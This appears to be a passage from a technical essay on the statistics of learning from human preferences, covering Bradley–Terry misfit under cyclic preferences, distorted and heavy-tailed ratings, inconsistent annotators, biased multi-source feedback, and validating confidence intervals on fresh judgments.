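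A planner that relies on the window after each of 10,000 answers also needs a union bound, which raises the half-width to about 0.079. Because the interval stops shrinking, the √T regret bound no longer applies, and the loss can grow linearly in T. The user must also know v. After a sudden drop, the interval can be wrong until enough old answers have left the window.

Comparing periods is an easier first step. In the example, separate Hoeffding intervals for the two halves of the data are 0.681 to 0.719 and 0.481 to 0.519, which do not overlap and so reveal the change.

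### When no reward fits the choices

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. To fit these preferences, the Bradley–Terry model would need r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) to each equal 0.85, but these three differences must add up to zero.

If each pair is compared equally often, the maximum-likelihood fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the usual large-sample 95% interval for the probability that A beats B is 0.475 to 0.525. With 10,000, it is 0.492 to 0.508. Both intervals exclude the true value of 0.7, and more data only narrow the interval around 0.5.

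If the data are unbalanced, the fitted ranking depends on which pairs people compared. If no one compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly, ranks A first, and predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. If the missing pair is A and B instead, the model ranks B first.

The model can also fit badly when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, again each 70% of the time. The fitted ranking is right, but the fitted probabilities are 64%, 64% and 76%.

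Singh and Davidov (2026) separate these problems in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* by splitting any set of average preferences into a part that comes from rewards and a part made of cycles. They test whether the cyclic part is zero, focusing on comparisons that record *how much* one option beats another. For yes/no answers, a standard likelihood-ratio test with 20 comparisons of each pair would detect the 70% cycle more than four times out of five.

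However, Singh and Davidov prove that their tests can detect a cycle only if people have compared all three pairs in some inconsistent triple. A dataset with just one pair of answers per prompt can't meet this condition if every answer has its own reward, so a good fit to such data doesn't show whether there are cycles.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, study how large a departure from the model must be for a test to detect it. With n options and k comparisons of every pair, this threshold shrinks like 1/√(nk). Even a small misfit can change which option ranks higher. In cases they construct, a departure of order 1/√n makes the fitted ranking disagree with the Borda ranking, which orders options by their average chance of beating the others.

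It is less clear how often people's preferences about AI outputs form cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when individuals have strict rankings, a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. The proof does not establish how often this condition holds. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier evidence that human choices can be inconsistent, but notes the lack of a curated dataset of such choices.

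*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) built artificial cycles from existing ratings by changing the criterion from pair to pair, for example from honesty to helpfulness. Models with an explicit cyclic component learned these preferences, so they can represent cycles, but the experiment does not show that people's own choices contain them.

One fix is to enlarge the confidence set to allow for the model's error. Every Bradley–Terry model is off by at least 0.2 on at least one of the three probabilities in the 70% cycle, because at least one of its predictions must be 50% or lower. Adding 0.2 to each side of the interval at 1,000 comparisons per pair gives 0.275 to 0.725. This interval contains the true value but does not show which answer people prefer, and more data cannot reduce its half-width below 0.2. In less symmetrical problems, the fitted model may be further from the truth than the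 best model in the class, so the allowance has to be larger.

The problem is even worse on the reward scale. At a reward gap of 5, the response probability is 0.993. Allowing for a misfit of one percentage point raises the upper end of the probability interval above 1, so the gap has no finite upper bound.

A planner can instead estimate each pair's probability separately. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the Hoeffding interval is ±0.043 and contains the true value of 0.7 with probability at least 95%. But the planner then has no information about pairs that nobody has judged, and it needs an objective that does not depend on reward, such as the win probability.

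### Biased ratings and heavy tails

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, compare numerical ratings with pairwise comparisons when the data are fixed and the task has one step. In their model, people distort rewards but keep them in the right order. Their main example is

rating = r² + r²ε|ε|,

where r is the true reward, between 0 and 1, and ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero. The average rating is r², so the best action still has the highest average rating.

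A pessimistic planner can still fail on such ratings. Ji and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently large dataset, there is a problem in which the planner loses a constant fraction of the reward range on average, even though the data cover the best action well. The planner has an approximate value for the noise variance, but it fails because it sets its penalty as if the noise had thin, Gaussian-like tails, and extreme values of ε|ε| are much more common than such tails imply.

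Suppose each of 1,000 actions has one rating, with noise ε|ε|, where ε is a standard Gaussian. This noise has variance 3. A union bound that assumes Gaussian tails with this variance subtracts a penalty of 7.7 from each rating at δ = 0.05. The chance that at least one lower bound is too high is then about 94%, rather than at most 5%. The planner picks the action with the highest lower bound, so it tends to pick one whose bound is too high.

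If the planner knows the noise distribution, it can use a larger penalty, and its policy approaches the best one, but the bias still slows learning. Near r = 0 the curve r² is almost flat, so an error of 0.01 in the average rating can correspond to an error of 0.1 in the reward. Rating errors shrink like 1/√n, but the suboptimality can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), so halving it can require 16 times as many ratings instead of 4 times as many.

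Comparisons avoid both problems if people follow the Bradley–Terry model with the *true* rewards. The suboptimality of Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method then shrinks like 1/√n, but the constants can be enormous. For a table of 420 state–action pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound contains a factor of about 8 × 10⁸.

The advantage disappears if people compare the distorted rewards r² instead. For two actions and ordinary noise with variance σ², Ji and colleagues state that finding the better action takes fewer than σ²/4 times as many ratings as comparisons. With Gaussian noise and a small gap, a direct calculation gives a ratio of about σ², so the printed factor of 1/4 seems too favourable to ratings. With either ratio, ratings need fewer samples when σ² is below 1. Ji and colleagues take the practical success of comparisons as a sign that people compare with less bias than they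 rate. Their theorems cannot establish this, because they take the amount of bias as an input.

A distortion that preserves the order of rewards is also harmless only when each choice is independent of the others, because it can change the order of their totals. Suppose one plan earns 0.5 at each of two steps, and another earns 0.8 and then 0.1. The first plan is better, with a total of 1.0 against 0.9. If people rate a reward of r as r², the totals become 0.50 and 0.65, and the planner chooses the second plan.

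Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in PRISM, the same annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 cases.

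A response probability already includes random inconsistency, but not inconsistency that leans in one direction. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this difference in ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, the verdicts depend on which annotators the developer keeps.

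### Several imperfect sources

Preference data often come from different groups of people. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagreed half the time. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, they named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 such comparisons.

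Both groups ranked the six models in the same order, because many of the differences cancelled out. Individual models' win rates still differed by up to 2.8 percentage points between the groups. If each model appeared in a third of the comparisons, or about 3,500, the Hoeffding half-width for its win rate would be 2.3 points. More data from the same group would narrow the interval but not reduce the difference between groups. Jha estimates that switching groups would change the order on a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time.

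An AI judge is not a neutral source. The three language models Jha tested agreed with the crowd 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate what such differences cost an optimistic learner. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the learner's episode with one from a reference policy. Each source may depart from the ideal response probability, but its absolute deviations may add up to at most ω over all the episodes. If the dynamics are known, the regret of their method is of order

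d√(K/M) + dω,

where d is the number of features. Regret here means lost probability of beating the reference policy. More sources reduce the random error in the first term, but not the second. Apart from the factor d and logarithms, no method can do better in the worst case.

Treating every source as perfect can lead to regret of about ω√K instead. With K = 10,000, M = 4, ω = 10 and all other factors set to 1, that is 1,000, compared with 60 for the corrected method. Where data are sparse, a few biased labels can shift the estimate, and an interval that allows only for random noise may then exclude the true value. An optimistic planner can keep acting on the error for many episodes.

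Enlarging the ellipsoid's radius in proportion to ω would make the bounds valid again, but the added error would still grow roughly as ω√K, because the radius multiplies the width in every episode and the widths add up to about √K. Shi and colleagues instead give less weight to comparisons that were very uncertain when the learner collected them, since a biased label has the most influence there. This limits the added error to a term proportional to ω.

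The main difficulty is that ω must grow more slowly than K. If a source is always off by two percentage points, ω is 0.02K, or 200 after 10,000 episodes, and the regret bound grows in proportion to K. Lasting differences like those between Jha's experts and crowdworkers can easily be this large, and the lower bound means no weighting scheme can remove their worst-case effect.

The user must also supply an upper limit on ω. If this limit is too low, the only remaining guarantee is that the regret cannot exceed K. If the learner must also learn the dynamics, the bound gains a term that grows like √K and does not shrink with more sources.

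### Checking intervals against new answers

A test on new answers, like the one described for ensembles, can also show whether an interval is out of date. In the example of falling adherence, the interval is 0.586 to 0.614, but θ is now 0.5. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test on 300 new answers would detect the error about 90% of the time, and a test on 100 would detect it about half the time.

Checking a claimed failure rate takes far more data. To conclude with 95% confidence that each interval misses at most 5% of the time, the developer needs to test 59 independent intervals and find no misses. The true probabilities are unknown, and estimating each one to within 0.03 takes about 1,000 answers, so the check would need roughly 60,000. Even then, it would provide little evidence about situations unlike those in the test, or about the chance that *at least one* of a planner's many intervals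 is wrong.

The new answers must also come from a source that reflects the planner's goal. If a system learns from crowdworkers but is meant to satisfy experts, its intervals can pass every test on new crowdworker answers and still fail to contain the experts' response probabilities. The developer has to collect some expert judgments to detect this. If raters reward flattery, new ratings from the same people will match the model's predictions, and only a different measure, such as whether the advice later proved correct, can reveal the problem.
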